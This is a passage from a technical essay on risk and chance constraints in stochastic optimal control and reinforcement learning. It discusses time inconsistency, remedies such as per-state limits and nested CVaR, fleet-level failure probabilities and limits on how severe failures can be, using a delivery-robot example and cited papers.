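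The rarer a situation is, the more risk the constraint permits in it. If a situation arises on 1% of runs, it can add at most one percentage point to the overall violation probability, so a 5% tolerance could permit certain failure there. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) illustrates this with a lottery. The constraint is that a person be broke at most 30% of the time in expectation. Without a win, the person is broke 20% of the time. A win is so unlikely that squandering the prize hardly changes the average, so the optimal plan squanders it.

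Suppose an operator checks on the robot after the first street and replans the remaining two with a fresh 5% tolerance. After an incident, the original plan no longer meets the tolerance, and the robot must go slow on the second street three times out of four. Without an incident, the new plan lets it go fast on both remaining streets whatever happens. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, call a series of problems time consistent if the strategy that is optimal at the start remains optimal for the problems posed later. They show that adding a probability constraint removes this property if the agent tracks only the ordinary state.

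Chong and colleagues also discuss an example by Haviv in which a limit is too strict partway through a run. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. Half of all runs enter a system that is in a bad state 20% of the time, whatever the agent does. The other half reach a choice between earning $10 a step and earning $20 a step but being in a bad state 10% of the time. An agent that starts at the choice can take the $20. One that starts at the beginning must take the $10, even though it has already avoided the other branch, because taking the $20 would bring the average over all runs to 15%.

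*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) treats such inconsistency as irrational. That seems too harsh when a company makes thousands of similar runs and cares only about its overall failure rate, because the original plan earns the most for that rate. But if the robot carries a passenger, the 22.5% risk after a bad start matters to that passenger, and the low risk on other days doesn't make up for it.

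### Remedies and their price

One remedy is to limit the risk in every state the agent may reach, as Shen and colleagues do for the next T steps. The designer can then re-impose the limit at any time without finding that the current policy violates it. The price in the three-street example is modest:

| Rule | Average reward | Overall violation probability | After an incident on the first street |
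|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for the whole run | 5.73 | 5% | 22.5% |
| 5% for the whole run, and a new plan with a fresh 5% after the first street | 5.66 | 4.2% | 5% |
| 5% from every situation still within budget | 5.53 | 1.8% | 5% |
| Never exceed the budget | 5.44 | 0% | 0% |

Replanning with a fresh tolerance can break the overall limit, unlike choosing one policy that respects the limit everywhere. Suppose the budget allowed no incidents. The best plan would go fast on the first street with probability 0.25, which uses the full 5%, and then go slow unless an incident had already occurred. If the operator granted a new 5% before each street, the robot would take the same 5% risk three times, and its overall violation probability would be 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

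A limit imposed in every state can also be impossible to meet. In Haviv's example, half of the runs exceed the limit whatever the agent does, so no policy would be acceptable. Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only what the agent's decisions can affect. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) describes a controller that relaxes the constraint by the smallest amount that makes the problem solvable again.

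Learning such a policy can be unstable. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require a deterministic policy that respects the limit in every state where this is possible. In their example, an agent can move left, towards failure, or right, towards a goal. Each step costs 1, so the agent prefers to end the run quickly by going left, but its failure probability must not exceed 85%. Always going left fails 89% of the time and always going right 59%. If the agent's current policy is to go right, a single move left looks acceptable, because the failure probability would be 82%. The agent therefore switches to always going left, which breaks the limit, so it switches back and repeats the cycle forever. Lee and colleagues prevent this by making the agent remember every constraint that an action has failed. The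 agent then settles on going right, which leaves much of the permitted risk unused. A random policy that went left on about 82% of its visits would use all of it, failing 85% of the time.

Alternatively, the agent can update its risk limit as it goes. In the three-street example, the 5% limit becomes 22.5% after an incident on the first street and 0.6% otherwise, and the original plan is optimal for each new limit. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) describes how adding one such state variable restores dynamic programming and time consistency. The agent can also keep the multiplier λ fixed instead of δ. Chong and colleagues show that the λ found at the start satisfies the optimality equation in every state the policy can reach, so the agent has no reason to change its plan.

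Wang and Gros turn this idea into a rule for controllers that plan again at every step. Each new plan must be at least γ times as likely to stay safe as the rest of the old plan would be from the current state, where γ is at most 1. The old plan always passes this test, so the controller always has an acceptable plan. The overall probability of safety is at least that of the first plan multiplied by all the γ's. If the first plan is 97% safe and the mission requires 95%, each of 20 new plans may reduce the remaining probability of safety by about 0.1% of its value. Carrying the limit forward doesn't reduce the reward compared with the original plan, but the robot's risk after a bad start stays at 22.5%.

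A more radical remedy changes how the agent measures risk. Chow and Pavone apply a one-step risk measure ρ, such as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), repeatedly from the end of the run to the beginning:

c₀ + ρ(c₁ + ρ(c₂ + …)).

At each step, the agent chooses an action and a risk limit for every state that may follow. The current cost plus the risk of those future limits must stay within the current limit. This avoids a problem with ordinary CVaR, which, unlike a chance constraint, can be acceptable in every possible future but unacceptable now. The earlier coin toss between two policies with equal CVaR was an example.

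Nested measures can be extremely cautious. With CVaR at δ = 0.1, the agent assumes the worst tenth of outcomes occurs at every step. After two steps, it can treat a one-in-a-hundred outcome as certain. In an example in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), an agent with this measure accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a very small chance of losing 5. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) adds that nested measures are harder to interpret. An operator can check a 5% failure rate against records, but no frequency in those records corresponds to a nested CVaR.

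### Failures over many runs

A tolerance that sounds small for one run may not be small for a fleet. At δ = 0.01, the probability of at least one violation in 100 independent runs is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

For all 100 runs to stay within budget with 95% probability, each run needs a tolerance δ of about 0.05%. Certifying the policy at that tolerance with a certification error of 5% would take about 5,800 runs without a violation, compared with 299 for δ = 0.01.

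If failures are not independent, the expected number of violations in 100 runs is still one, but the violations may occur together. Suppose 100 robots work on the same day, and there is a 1% chance of a storm that stops them all. The probability of at least one failure is then only 1%, but if it happens, the company loses the whole fleet. This fleet and one whose robots fail independently, each with probability 1%, satisfy the same chance constraint on each robot. A company that cares about the difference needs a constraint on the fleet's total.

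### How bad the failures are

Once a run has exceeded its budget, the chance constraint gives the agent no reason to limit further damage. In the three-street example, the robot goes fast on the third street even after two incidents, so the probability of three incidents is 0.8%. If the designer adds a second chance constraint that allows three incidents on at most 0.1% of runs, the robot usually slows down after the second incident. The average reward falls only from 5.73 to about 5.70, because the change affects so few runs.

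Adding a constraint on CVaR can do the same job, but its limit must be higher than the budget, or the chance constraint becomes redundant. For the four policies compared earlier, a designer could require that the cost exceed 10 on at most 5% of runs and that the CVaR be at most 15. Policy C, which sometimes costs 12, meets both constraints. Policy B, which sometimes costs 1,000, meets only the first.

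A designer who already tracks the remaining budget can easily add a higher threshold as one more constraint in the linear program, although the table must then record how far the budget has gone below zero. For CVaR, the designer searches over trial thresholds η, solving the program with one extra constraint for each.

*Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) limits the CVaR of the distance from the safe set at each stage, given the information available by then. This constraint limits the severity of failures and is time-consistent, meaning that the plan still meets the limit when the operator checks it midway.

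Limits on the severity of failures do not prevent deliberate failures that do little damage. A delivery robot that stays at the depot causes no damage, so it satisfies any limit on the size of its losses, and the designer still has to change the objective to make it leave.
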